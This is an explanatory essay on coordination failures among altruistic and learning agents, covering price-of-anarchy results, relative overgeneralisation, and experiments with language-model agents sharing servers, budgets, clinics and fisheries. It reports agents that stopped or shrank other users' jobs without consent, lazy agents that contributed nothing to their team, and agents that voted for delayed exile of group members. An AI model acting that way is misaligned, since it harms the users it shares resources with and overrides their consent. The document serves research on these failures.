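If both are selfish, Ann keeps the car whatever Ben does, so Ben works in town and the total is 12. If each instead gives the other's well-being half as much weight as their own, Ann lends the car whatever Ben does. For instance, if Ben works in town, lending is worth 10.5 to her (7 + 3.5) and keeping the car is worth 10 (8 + 2). Once Ann lends the car, Ben prefers the distant job, which is worth 11 to him, to the job in town, which is worth 10.5 (7 + 3.5). The total falls from 12 to 11. Each case has only one equilibrium, so the lower total is not a coordination failure. If they gave each other full weight, Ann would lend the car, Ben would work in town and the total would be 14.

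This effect has limits. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (2012) considers groups in which everyone is equally altruistic, and finds that increasing altruism can lower welfare only if the equilibria are unstable. This is reassuring if behaviour shifts gradually as people grow more altruistic. However, Ann and Ben jump from one stable outcome to another when the weight they give each other passes one third, and a jump can lower welfare.

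### How bad can the worst equilibrium be?

In a game where agents try to keep costs low, the price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. When the agents produce benefits instead, both ratios are inverted, so 1 still means no loss. For Whiff and Poof, the price of anarchy is 10/6, or about 1.67, and the price of stability is 1, because the best outcome, in which both push their buttons, is an equilibrium.

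Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, calculated how these ratios change with altruism. In their model, an agent with altruism level α tries to minimise

(1 − α) × own cost + α × total cost.

At α = 0 the agent is selfish, and at α = 1 it cares only about the total.

The boiler example leads to their result for cost sharing. Suppose n agents, at least two, all use a facility that costs K, and another facility costs 1. An agent who stays has a perceived cost of (1 − α)K/n + αK. An agent who leaves alone pays 1 for the other facility and raises the total to K + 1, so its perceived cost is (1 − α) + α(K + 1), which equals 1 + αK. Staying is at least as good if

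(1 − α)K/n ≤ 1, or K ≤ n/(1 − α).

The best total cost is 1, so the price of anarchy can be as high as n/(1 − α). With ten agents, that is 10 if they are selfish, 20 at α = ½ and 100 at α = 0.9. Fully altruistic agents can get stuck at a facility of any cost. Chen and colleagues also prove that the price of anarchy never exceeds n/(1 − α) in cost-sharing games of this type.

Altruism does less damage in linear congestion games, where agents choose routes or other sets of resources and the delay on each resource rises in a straight line with the number of users. The price of anarchy is (5 + 4α)/(2 + α), which rises from 2.5 to 3 as the altruism level α goes from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues give an example that reaches this bound. At α = 1, it is equivalent to three couriers using three bridges and three tunnels. A bridge delays each courier on it by twice its number of users, and a tunnel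 delays each courier in it by its number of users. Each courier can take a short route of one bridge and one tunnel or a long route of two bridges and one tunnel.

If all three take their short routes, they don't overlap and each is delayed by 3, for a total of 9. If all three take their long routes, two couriers share each bridge, so each is delayed by 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 and the total is 27. If one of them then switches to the short route, its bridge already carries both of the others and its tunnel carries one of them. The extra delay there cancels the saving elsewhere, so the total is still 27 and a courier who cares only about the total has no reason to switch alone.

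Chen and colleagues also consider utility games, in which welfare depends on everything the agents together provide, with diminishing returns. The price of anarchy is 2 at every level of altruism. For example, suppose Ann can visit either the north or the south village, Ben can visit only the north village or stay at home, and welfare is the number of villages that get a visit. If Ann goes north and Ben stays at home, welfare is 1. It stays at 1 if only Ann switches to the south village or only Ben switches to the north village, but it would be 2 if both switched.

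Altruism does help in some games. If everyone in a linear congestion game chooses one resource from the same list, such as one of several parallel roads, the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 to 1 as altruism rises. But if agents can choose at random, the price of anarchy is at least 2 at every level of altruism.

| | Formula | α = 0 | α = ½ | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Price of anarchy** | | | | |
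| Cost sharing, 10 agents | n/(1 − α) | 10 | 20 | no limit |
| Linear congestion | (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Utility games | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear congestion, one resource each | 4/(3 + α) | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |
| **Price of stability, at most** | | | | |
| Cost sharing, 10 agents | (1 − α)Hₙ + α | 2.93 | 1.96 | 1 |
| Linear congestion | 2/(1 + α) | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |

Hₙ stands for 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

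The bounds on the price of stability fall as altruism rises, even in games where the price of anarchy goes up. Bilò (2013), in *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, recounts Robert Rosenthal's proof that selfish agents in a congestion game also settle at the local optima of a single quantity, the potential, which differs from the total cost. On a road where the delay equals the number of users, x, the potential is x(x + 1)/2 and the total delay is x². Chen and colleagues show that when everyone has altruism level α, the potential becomes a mixture, with weight 1 − α on the selfish potential and α on the total cost. The lowest point of the mixture is always an equilibrium. As α rises, the mixture gets closer to the total cost, and at α = 1 its lowest point is the best outcome.

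The price of anarchy can rise at the same time because altruists are less willing to leave a bad arrangement. A selfish agent leaves when it benefits from doing so, even if this makes the others temporarily worse off, and they may then follow to everyone's benefit. An altruist stays to avoid causing that temporary loss.

Agents who care more about others than about themselves can do even worse. Bilò notes that the price of anarchy in linear congestion games has no upper limit for such agents. Two drivers who care only about each other's journeys may stay on separate, needlessly slow roads, because switching would save only their own time.

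These ratios describe the worst equilibrium in the worst game of each kind. They don't measure how often real agents reach such an equilibrium, so a higher price of anarchy doesn't mean that altruism makes things worse on average. But the ratios do show that replacing selfish agents with altruistic ones gives no general protection against a bad equilibrium.

### Mixing selfish and altruistic agents

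In the games in the table, everyone is equally altruistic. In practice, some agents may be altruistic and others selfish, or people may care about their friends and ignore strangers.

Mixing altruism and selfishness in a population is sometimes harmless. When each agent chooses one resource from the same list, Chen and colleagues prove that adding full altruists to a selfish population lowers the upper limit on the price of anarchy from 4/3 with no altruists to 1.2 when half the agents are altruists and 1 when all are. But for linear congestion games in general, Bilò shows that the price of anarchy can reach 17/3, or about 5.7, if some pairs of agents care about each other as much as about themselves and other pairs don't care about each other at all. This is higher than when all agents are selfish (2.5) or all are altruistic (3).

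Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, studied large populations in which everyone chooses between two actions. One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 21 each and two defectors get 20 each, but when a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector 22. A mixed pair therefore gets 23 in total, while two defectors get 40. If a share u of the population cooperates, average welfare is

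W(u) = 18u² − 17u + 20.

Selfish people always defect, so an entirely selfish population has an average welfare of 20. Altruists choose whichever action raises the average. One more cooperator lowers the average when fewer than about 47% of people cooperate, because cooperators then mostly meet defectors, and raises it when more do. If altruists make up less than 47% of the population, they defect like everyone else, and average welfare stays at 20. If there are more of them, they can settle at 47% cooperation, where neither action is better than the other. Average welfare is lowest at this point, at about 16, which is 20% less than if everyone were selfish.

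That equilibrium is fragile, because a slight rise in cooperation would give every altruist a reason to cooperate. But the harm can also occur in a stable equilibrium. If 60% of the population are altruists who all cooperate, and everyone else defects, average welfare is about 16.3. This equilibrium is stable because any altruist who defected alone would lower the average further.

Hill and colleagues prove that altruists can do this kind of harm only if welfare is convex, meaning that a mixture of the two actions yields no more welfare than the weighted average of what each yields when everyone chooses it. When welfare is concave, altruists never make things worse. In another of their examples, where welfare is concave, altruists raise the average payoff from 2 to 3.125 once they make up three quarters of the population.

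In the convex example, a population of only altruists could reach 21 by cooperating. But until altruists make up about 94% of the population, they would do more good if they all defected.

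## Why do learning agents miss a better equilibrium?

Whiff and Poof know what every combination of their choices is worth. Agents trained by reinforcement learning usually have to find this out by acting together and seeing what reward they get.

If every agent gets the same team reward, the agents are playing a common-interest game, so the best outcome is an equilibrium, but worse equilibria may also exist. Which equilibrium the agents reach depends heavily on early training, when they are all still choosing actions more or less at random.

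### Judging an action by what partners do at random

*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) uses a game with two agents and three actions. Each number is the reward that both agents receive.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 3 | −6 | −6 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −6 | 0 | 0 |
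| Agent 1 plays C | −6 | 0 | 0 |

If an agent's partner plays A with probability p, playing A is worth 3p − 6(1 − p) on average, which equals 9p − 6. Playing B or C is worth −6p. So A is the better choice only if

9p − 6 > −6p, or p > 2/5.

Two agents that each pick among three actions at random play A with probability p = 1/3. At that point A is worth −3 on average and the other actions −2, so both agents begin to play A less. This makes A even worse compared with the others. By the time p has fallen to 0.1, A is worth −5.1 and the others −0.6. The agents eventually stop playing A and get 0 each, although they would get 3 each if both played A.

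This is called relative overgeneralisation. An agent avoids the action it needs for the best outcome because that action does badly on average against partners who are still exploring. Each agent correctly learns that A is a poor choice against a random partner, but its partner plays randomly only at the start of training.

Even a useless extra action can change what agents learn. C does exactly what B does, but without C an exploring agent would play A half the time. That is above the 2/5 threshold, so both agents would learn to play A.

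In an example from Garrido-Merchán, two agents each choose one of three actions. If they choose the same one, they earn 10, 6 or 4, depending on the action. They lose 20 if one chooses the first action and the other chooses the second, and they get 0 from any other mismatch. With a partner who chooses at random, the three actions earn −3.3, −4.7 and 1.3 on average. The third action has the best average because it never leads to a loss, so independent learners choose it and end up in the worst of the three equilibria.

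### The climbing game

Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier introduced a harder test in 1998, known as the climbing game. Again, both agents receive the number shown.

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 1 plays C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Against a random partner, Agent 1 averages −6.3 from A, −5.7 from B and 1.7 from C, while Agent 2 averages −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both agents therefore move towards C.

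Palmer, Savani and Tuyls (2019), in *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace what happens next if the agents keep experimenting a little. Agent 1 finds that playing B against C earns 6 instead of 5, and switches. Agent 2 then finds that playing B as well raises the reward to 7. The agents stay there because either one would bring the reward down to −30 by switching to A alone, and would also lower it by going back to C. A would become Agent 1's best choice only if Agent 2 played A more than 73% of the time and B otherwise. For Agent 2 to prefer A, Agent 1 would have to play it more than 77% of the time and B otherwise.

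Giving the agents more information during training does not necessarily solve this problem. Many training methods give each agent a critic, a model that estimates how good the agent's actions are. A decentralised critic uses only its own agent's actions, while a centralised critic uses everyone's and so can learn that A with A is worth 11. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) prove in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that accurate critics of either kind push an agent's policy in the same direction on average. The agent controls only its own action, so even when the critic has the whole table right, training averages the table over whatever the partner currently does. During random exploration, this gives the same −6.3 for A as before.

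Lyu and colleagues then ran the climbing game 50 times with each method. With either kind of critic, the agents learned to both play C, which is worth 5, while a single controller choosing both actions always found the pair worth 11.

The agents therefore did not reach even the equilibrium worth 7, since Agent 1 could have gained by switching to B. Exploration probably explains this too. If Agent 2 tries A and B equally often, B is better than C for Agent 1 only once Agent 2 tries each less than 4% of the time. By then, Agent 1 may have almost stopped trying B.

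### Risk dominance

In the stag hunt, hunting the stag gives a reward of 4 with a partner and 1 alone, while hunting hare always gives 3. If the partner hunts the stag with probability p, the expected reward for joining in is 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p. This is more than 3 only if p is above 2/3.

Hunting hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game like this one, that means hunting hare has a higher expected payoff than hunting stag (3 against 2.5) when the partner is equally likely to choose either action. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's general test multiplies together what each player would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 for stag and 2 × 2 = 4 for hare.

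Garrido-Merchán calculates what happens if the hunters keep making occasional mistakes. The hunters take turns reconsidering their choices, and each picks an action with probability proportional to e^(β × payoff), so a higher β means fewer mistakes.

| β | Time both hunt the stag | Time both hunt hare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.9% | 42.7% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

These are long-run shares, so more training won't change them. Garrido-Merchán treats this as a warning about cooperative agents in general, but the hunters do not share a reward. If each received the average of the two payoffs, a mismatch would give both of them 2. Hunting the stag would then be better whenever p was above 1/3, and at β = 2 the shares in the table would swap, so both would hunt the stag 85.3% of the time.

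The same is true of any two-agent, two-action game with a team reward and two equilibria in which the agents match. Leaving either equilibrium leads to the same mismatched outcomes, so the agents always lose more by leaving the better one. A team reward therefore removes this bias towards the safe equilibrium, but relative overgeneralisation can still occur with a third action, as in the climbing game, or with more agents, as with the ten graduates choosing between campaigning and charity.

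Bad luck can also lead agents to the worse equilibrium. Corrado and Hanna (2025), in *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies*, give an example in which two agents get 12 each if both play A and 2 each if both play B. If they differ, the one playing A gets 0 and the other gets 6. Against a partner who chooses at random, A earns 6 on average and B earns 4, so exploration should lead both agents to A. But if both choose at random in four games, there is a 1 in 16 chance that they mismatch every time. If each has played both actions in those games, A has earned 0 every time and B has earned 6, so both agents shift towards B.

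Corrado and Hanna reduced this kind of error by having a central program choose the agents' actions during training, so that each combination came up about as often as it should. Across 100 runs per method, this raised the success rate by 15 percentage points in a small grid world, 19 in a task where two agents must push a boulder together, and 10 in a foraging task. These gains don't show that better sampling solves relative overgeneralisation, because Corrado and Hanna had changed the rewards in some games so that random exploration pointed towards the best outcome. The method also becomes harder to use as teams grow, because ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million combinations.

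### Lazy agents

An agent trained on a team reward can also learn to keep out of the way. Suppose one robot has learned to clear a table alone, which earns the team a reward of 10. With practice, a second robot could raise this to 12, but its first clumsy attempts lower it to 8, so it learns to stand still. This is the lazy-agent problem, in which one agent learns the task and the others learn to do nothing. Standing still is only a local optimum, because small changes in the second robot's behaviour lower the reward, but switching straight to skilled help would raise it.

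Teams of language models can develop a similar problem. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies ReMA, a system in which one agent plans how to solve a mathematics problem and another carries out the steps. The agents take turns, and the only reward depends on the final answer. To measure an agent's influence, the researchers hid one of its messages from the model and checked how much this changed the predictions for the next message. The second agent's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero. It often left its messages blank, or copied or summarised the planner's.

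The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5.

| | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, trained alone | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| ReMA team | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| Repaired team | 58.4 | 62.5 |

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides the credit for a conversation by its number of turns. If a two-turn and a four-turn conversation both reach the right answer, each turn of the shorter one gets twice the weight. Conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter early in training, so training reinforced them more strongly. The researchers argue that failed conversations produce the same bias. This is less convincing, because dividing by fewer turns should also increase the penalty for a short failure.

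The repaired team drops this division, gives credit for messages that influence what follows, and lets the second agent discard its earlier work and start again. On a benchmark of olympiad problems, the smaller repaired team scored 52.3. Its score fell to 47.9 when the researchers restored the division, to 45.3 without the credit for influence, and to 50.6 without the restarts. Making the second agent work harder seems to account for most of the gain, but not all of it.

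These are small models, and the formula is specific to one training method. But a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), lists five failures that recur in work on language-model teams, including lazy agents under a shared reward.

### Optimistic and lenient learning

If averaging over a partner's mistakes causes relative overgeneralisation, an agent could instead judge each action by the best result it has ever produced. In the climbing game, A then scores 11, B scores 7, and C scores 5 or 6 depending on the agent, so both agents choose A. Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller proposed a learning rule of this kind in 2000, in which estimates can go up but never down. They gave a brief proof that it finds the best outcome when only the agents' own choices are random.

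Random rewards can mislead an agent that remembers only the best result of each action. Palmer and colleagues describe a version of the climbing game in which the reward when both agents choose B is either 14 or 0, with equal probability. The average is still 7, but such an agent values B at 14 and A at 11. Both agents therefore choose B and get an average of 4 less per round than if both had chosen A.

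A compromise called hysteretic learning takes bad news into account, but gives it less weight. If an agent's estimate is Q and it receives a reward r, the estimate changes by

- α(r − Q) if r is above Q;
- β(r − Q) if r is below Q, where β is smaller than α.

If both agents keep playing B in the noisy game, the upward and downward changes balance when α(14 − Q) = βQ, so Q settles around 14α/(α + β). If β is a tenth of α, this is 12.7, which is more than the 11 available from A. Raising β above about 27% of α brings Q below 11. But in the ordinary climbing game, agents with β this high relative to α go back to preferring C while their partners explore at random.

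Lenient learning gives disappointing results more weight over time. An agent ignores a disappointing result with probability 1 − e^(−KT), where K is a constant and T is a "temperature" that falls each time the agent tries that action. At first the agent ignores almost all such results, and later it comes close to taking an ordinary average. This works better with noisy rewards, provided that the partners have learned to coordinate before the agent stops ignoring disappointing results.

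Palmer and colleagues tested both rules in a larger game, where two simulated firefighters each make an irreversible choice that determines how well they put out a fire. Both rules did fairly well when the agents could see each other choose, but led to worse outcomes when they couldn't. Lenient agents were open to misleading rewards if they stayed forgiving, and averaging brought back relative overgeneralisation. Palmer and colleagues' own method, which discards episodes whose total reward falls outside a range that widens during training, consistently found the best outcome in both settings, with and without noisy rewards.

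More recent work applies optimism to policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that do better than expected and lower the probability of those that do worse. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, removed the lowering step, so a disappointing result no longer counts directly against an action. Their agents found the best outcome in simple games like the climbing game. They also beat strong alternatives on 13 of 19 tasks, which included simulated robots and a cooking game, and matched them on the other six. Zhao and colleagues left noisy rewards to future work.

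*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats optimism as a willingness to take risks on a partner. In its grid world, the best meeting place carries a penalty of 10 if the partner strays to a neighbouring position, while a worse meeting place penalises straying less. Ordinary learners often settle on the worse place, and optimistic updates make the best one easier to reach. Whether optimism is sensible depends on why the partner strays, because a partner that is still learning may stop, but one with an unreliable motor will keep incurring the penalty.

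Optimism can also amplify an agent's own errors. If several estimates are partly guesswork, the highest is likely to be one that is too high. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QSIM*, study this in methods that train agents towards the highest estimated value of any joint action. With N agents, k actions each, and independent normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, they prove that the average overestimate is at most

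σ√(2N ln k).

Quadrupling the number of agents therefore doubles this limit, though the actual error may be much smaller. The proposed remedy replaces the highest estimate with a weighted average of the estimates for the apparently best joint action and for others that differ from it in one agent's choice. Adding this to several existing methods improved both performance and stability. It also brings back some of the averaging that optimistic learners try to avoid, but only over joint actions close to the apparently best one.

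## What happens when each person has a separate agent?

The learning agents described so far shared one reward. An assistant that books appointments or runs computing jobs for one person usually pursues what that person wants but shares calendars, budgets and machines with other people's assistants. Even if every assistant serves its own user sensibly, the users can end up worse off as a group.

A bad outcome can have two causes. In a conflict of interest, one user can gain only if another loses, as when two patients want the last appointment. In a failure to coordinate, the agents miss a combination of choices that would have served more users, or served all of them better. The same outcome can involve both, but only the failure to coordinate is avoidable.

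### Two servers

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a simulation in which avoidable failures are easy to tell apart from unavoidable ones. Nine agents each have one computing job left and one last chance to submit it. Server A can process six jobs and server B two, and a server with too many requests picks among them at random. At least one job must fail, because there is room for only eight. But if all nine agents choose A, three jobs fail and B is unused, so two of the failures are avoidable.

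All the users would be better off if a lottery sent seven agents to A and two to B. Each job would then have an 8 in 9 chance of finishing, or about 89%, compared with 6 in 9, or about 67%, when everyone chooses A.

Ezaki and colleagues point out that crowding onto A is not an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to B alone would be certain to succeed. If each agent makes a definite choice and knows the capacities and the number of jobs, the only equilibrium is seven agents on A and two on B. The price of anarchy is then 1, so these agents would lose nothing if they could reach that equilibrium.

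The full simulation starts with 16 jobs. Server A fails and later recovers, but the status report that every agent reads still lists it as unavailable. The researchers scripted the first three rounds so that every group reached the last round in the same state. They then gave some groups a record showing that A had just processed a request. With this record, four of the five models sent almost every valid request to A and completed about 6 jobs. The fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured the smaller server and completed 4.88 on average.

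Shared evidence caused crowding because the agents had identical prompts and could not see each other's choices. They therefore all chose A with the same probability, and convincing evidence that A worked pushed this probability close to 1. The evidence gave them no way to decide which of them should use B. If each agent independently chose A with probability p, the expected number of finished jobs would peak at 7.40, when p is about 0.74.

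The evidence still helped GPT-6.1 Sol, which had hardly tried A without it, by raising completions from 2.12 to 6.00. Crowding did no harm when only six jobs remained or when the agents had a second round.

Ezaki and colleagues then added a number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt, without saying what it was for. Some groups got nine different numbers, while in others every agent got the same one. Each number appeared equally often in the two conditions. The table shows the average number of jobs completed, out of a possible 8.

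| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol sent almost the same share of requests to A in both conditions with numbers (160 and 158 out of 216). In a related test, it never chose B when its number was below 0.7, but chose B two thirds of the time when the number was higher. Groups therefore split between the servers when their agents had different numbers and moved together when they shared one.

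Luna and Haiku mostly ignored the numbers. An explicit rule then sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and let the rest choose. This raised Haiku's completions from 6.00 to 7.33 but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25, because many of the Luna agents that were free to choose also went to B.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

The agents in the server experiment could not talk to each other, and messages might have let them agree on who should go where. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that could talk, in more realistic settings. They compared teams, in which each user has a separate agent, with a coordinator, a single agent that serves all the users. They used Qwen3.8-max, two GPT models (GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), though not all five in every setting. Their 77 scenarios fall into four environments:

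- a compute budget that 4 to 16 researchers share overnight, which is too small for all their jobs (25 scenarios);
- a queue of four code changes that need time on one or two test machines before a release deadline (3 scenarios);
- a fully booked clinic, where urgent patients need appointments and any patient who loses a slot needs a new one (24 scenarios);
- a group food order, restaurant reservation or trip, in which one user makes a specific request (25 scenarios).

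The table gives results for the two Claude models, with teams that could exchange messages. For the budget and the queue, the score is a percentage of the best possible total value. For the clinic, it is the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without leaving a displaced patient unbooked. For group orders, it is the percentage of runs that honoured the request.

| | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
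|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Code queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, facts in one call | 83 | 71 | 89 | 85 |
| Clinic, facts scattered | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 |
| Group orders | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

In one compute-budget scenario, four researchers had jobs that needed 288 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) but a budget of only 100 million, so there weren't enough tokens for every job. Teams also wasted tokens on jobs that never finished. This waste was the factor most strongly associated with the lower scores of larger teams. Late starts and inactive agents also played a part. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents took at least one action, but in teams of sixteen only 10% and 25% did. Teams without messages did even worse, reaching 7% of the optimum with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

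GPT and Qwen agents interfered with other users' jobs, stopping or shrinking them without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, according to a Claude model that judged the transcripts. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The score is the total value of everyone's finished work, so an agent can raise it by stopping another user's less valuable job, even though this leaves that user worse off.

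Adding a team lead with no jobs of its own raised scores at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points, whether the lead controlled the jobs or only gave advice. With four or eight users, a lead told to rank jobs strictly by value beat the coordinator. However, every lead was told to spend the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone. Some of the lead's advantage may therefore come from clearer instructions.

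In the code queue, clear priorities mattered more than having a lead. In the hardest scenario, with one test machine, Opus 5 teams reached 65% of the best plan and Sonnet 5 teams 55%. Adding a lead without guidance lowered these scores to 38% and 44%. When the lead and the agents knew the release manager's order of priority, and the lead dropped the last change at once, the teams reached 95% and 96%. Opus 5 agents that knew the order reached 97% without a lead. Sonnet 5 agents reached 67% with the order alone, and 95% when their instructions also said to drop the last change. The results for teams that knew the order come from only four or five runs each.

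In the clinic, the researchers varied whether one call contained all the facts about a patient. In one scenario with scattered facts, a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin rings to move next week's blood test. Later, his daughter rings another agent about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has put her father on an antibiotic. Together, these facts mean he needs the test the same day. Teams scored 8 to 36 points below their coordinators when facts were scattered, depending on the model. For Sonnet 5 and both GPT models, the gap was at most about four points when one call contained everything.

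Messages often did not help teams in the clinic. Teams without messages could still read shared patient notes, and for four of the five models they did at least as well as teams with messages. With Opus 5, teams without messages succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for teams with messages in matching runs. When facts were scattered, Qwen's teams without messages also roughly matched its coordinator.

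Missing information explains only part of the clinic results. In 80% of the cases where an Opus 5 team failed a patient whose facts were scattered across agents, at least one agent had all of them by the end of the run. Opus 5 agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment, while Sonnet 5 agents often offered advice or a place on the waiting list.

Paliskara and colleagues then instructed the agents not to pass urgent patients off to alternatives, to act on facts heard from other callers, and to book before ending a call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5. Both teams overtook their coordinators, which scored 84.3% and 74.2%. The coordinators did not get these instructions and might also have improved with them. Still, the size of the gain suggests that much of the problem came from how each agent handled its own caller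 rather than from a conflict between patients.

One of the food orders involves almost no conflict. Darius, who has coeliac disease, left a note asking the team not to spend the shared budget on expensive certified dishes for him, because two gluten-free sides are enough. An order that follows the note costs $91.90 of the $92 budget and still covers everyone else's dinner. Yet across all the group orders and bookings, teams honoured the user's request about half as often as coordinators did. In 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that violated the request.

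The main problem seems to have been timing. When a team placed an order or booking, someone had almost always sent the request to the agent responsible, but that agent had received it in time in only 47% to 67% of cases. Rerunning failed cases with a check that blocked the purchase while the agent had unread messages fixed 73% of them for Opus 5 and 62% for Sonnet 5, compared with 46% and 30% when rerun unchanged. Letting only a lead complete the purchase made almost no difference, although having a lead did make a difference in the compute-budget environment.

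### Sharing a fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could share a resource without destroying it. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose their catches and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the group can take 50 tons every month. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good.

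The five agents get 20 tons each if they empty the lake in the first month, and 120 tons each if they hold back for the full twelve months. Their interests partly conflict, because an agent can gain by taking a little more than its share while the others hold back, but a collapse leaves all of them much worse off.

GPT-4o, the best of the 15 models, sustained the resource for all twelve months in 53% of runs across the fishery and two equivalent scenarios. Most models never managed it. Overuse rose by about 22% when the agents could not talk. Reminding agents what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount prolonged survival by four months on average. When a greedy newcomer joined a group of GPT-4o agents, their success rate fell from 53% to 33%.

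*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) let newer models govern the fishery by writing laws as short computer programs, previewing their effects and voting on them. Each agent needed seven units of fish per round and eventually starved without them. When fish were plentiful, the share of groups that lasted twelve rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them. This is weak evidence that self-government helped, because the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

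In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28 units a round, enough for four agents but not five, so the conflict is real. Laws raised the success rate only from 0% to 2.5%. Agents in all versions of the game often proposed removing members, but only 1.6% of these proposals passed when the preview named a victim. Rehm then took one law from the simulation and varied when it would remove someone. Agents approved it 8% of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen later and the ballot named nobody. Most agents voting on the delayed removal mentioned it in their reasons, so they had noticed it.

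In this harshest version, letting the models reason at length raised the success rate to 27.5%, and so did giving the group a treasury of 100 units. But Rehm counts exile as a success as long as nobody starves. The treasury did far better for the worst-off agent, because ten of its eleven successes kept all five agents, while all eleven with longer reasoning involved removing members.

### Paying to prevent a disaster

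Caution can also be wasteful. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, a disaster destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

If the group shares the cost equally, each player pays 20 and keeps 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average, which is 4 at p = 0.9 and 36 at p = 0.1. Paying is therefore better for the group only if p is above ½. Everyone paying nothing is always an equilibrium, because no player can reach the target alone. Reaching the target exactly is also an equilibrium if nobody pays more than 40p, which is possible only if p is at least ½.

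Four of the five models paid about 20 at every risk above zero, and four of the five also paid at zero risk. Their groups looked cooperative but lost money when the risk was low. Three models could usually identify the more profitable strategy, but contributed about the same amount at every risk level. With a prompt specifying that only the player's own payoff mattered, most models paid far less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna switched from paying little at low risk to paying its share at high risk.

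A single player could also make a careful group miss the target. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. If the other five players contribute 2 every round, the pool ends at 118, short of the target. At p = 0.9, keeping the last 2 units lowers that player's own average payoff from 20 to 2.2. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target in these tests, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

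Copying successful agents may not fix this. Within any one game, players who pay less earn more than the others unless a disaster is certain, even if their low payments make the group miss its target. Huynh and colleagues simulated six agents that tended to imitate whichever earned more, and the model that paid least became the most common. At p = 0.9, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of models chosen at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, imitation instead favoured Gemini when p was 0.5 or 0.9.

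### What a coordinator needs from its users

The coordinator in *Worse Together* had advantages that users may not want to grant. For the team dinner, it could read the private food and health notes of all four colleagues, including Darius's diagnosis, while each agent in a team could read only its own user's notes. It also made decisions for everyone, including whose jobs to drop. The experiments therefore vary access and authority as well as the number of agents.

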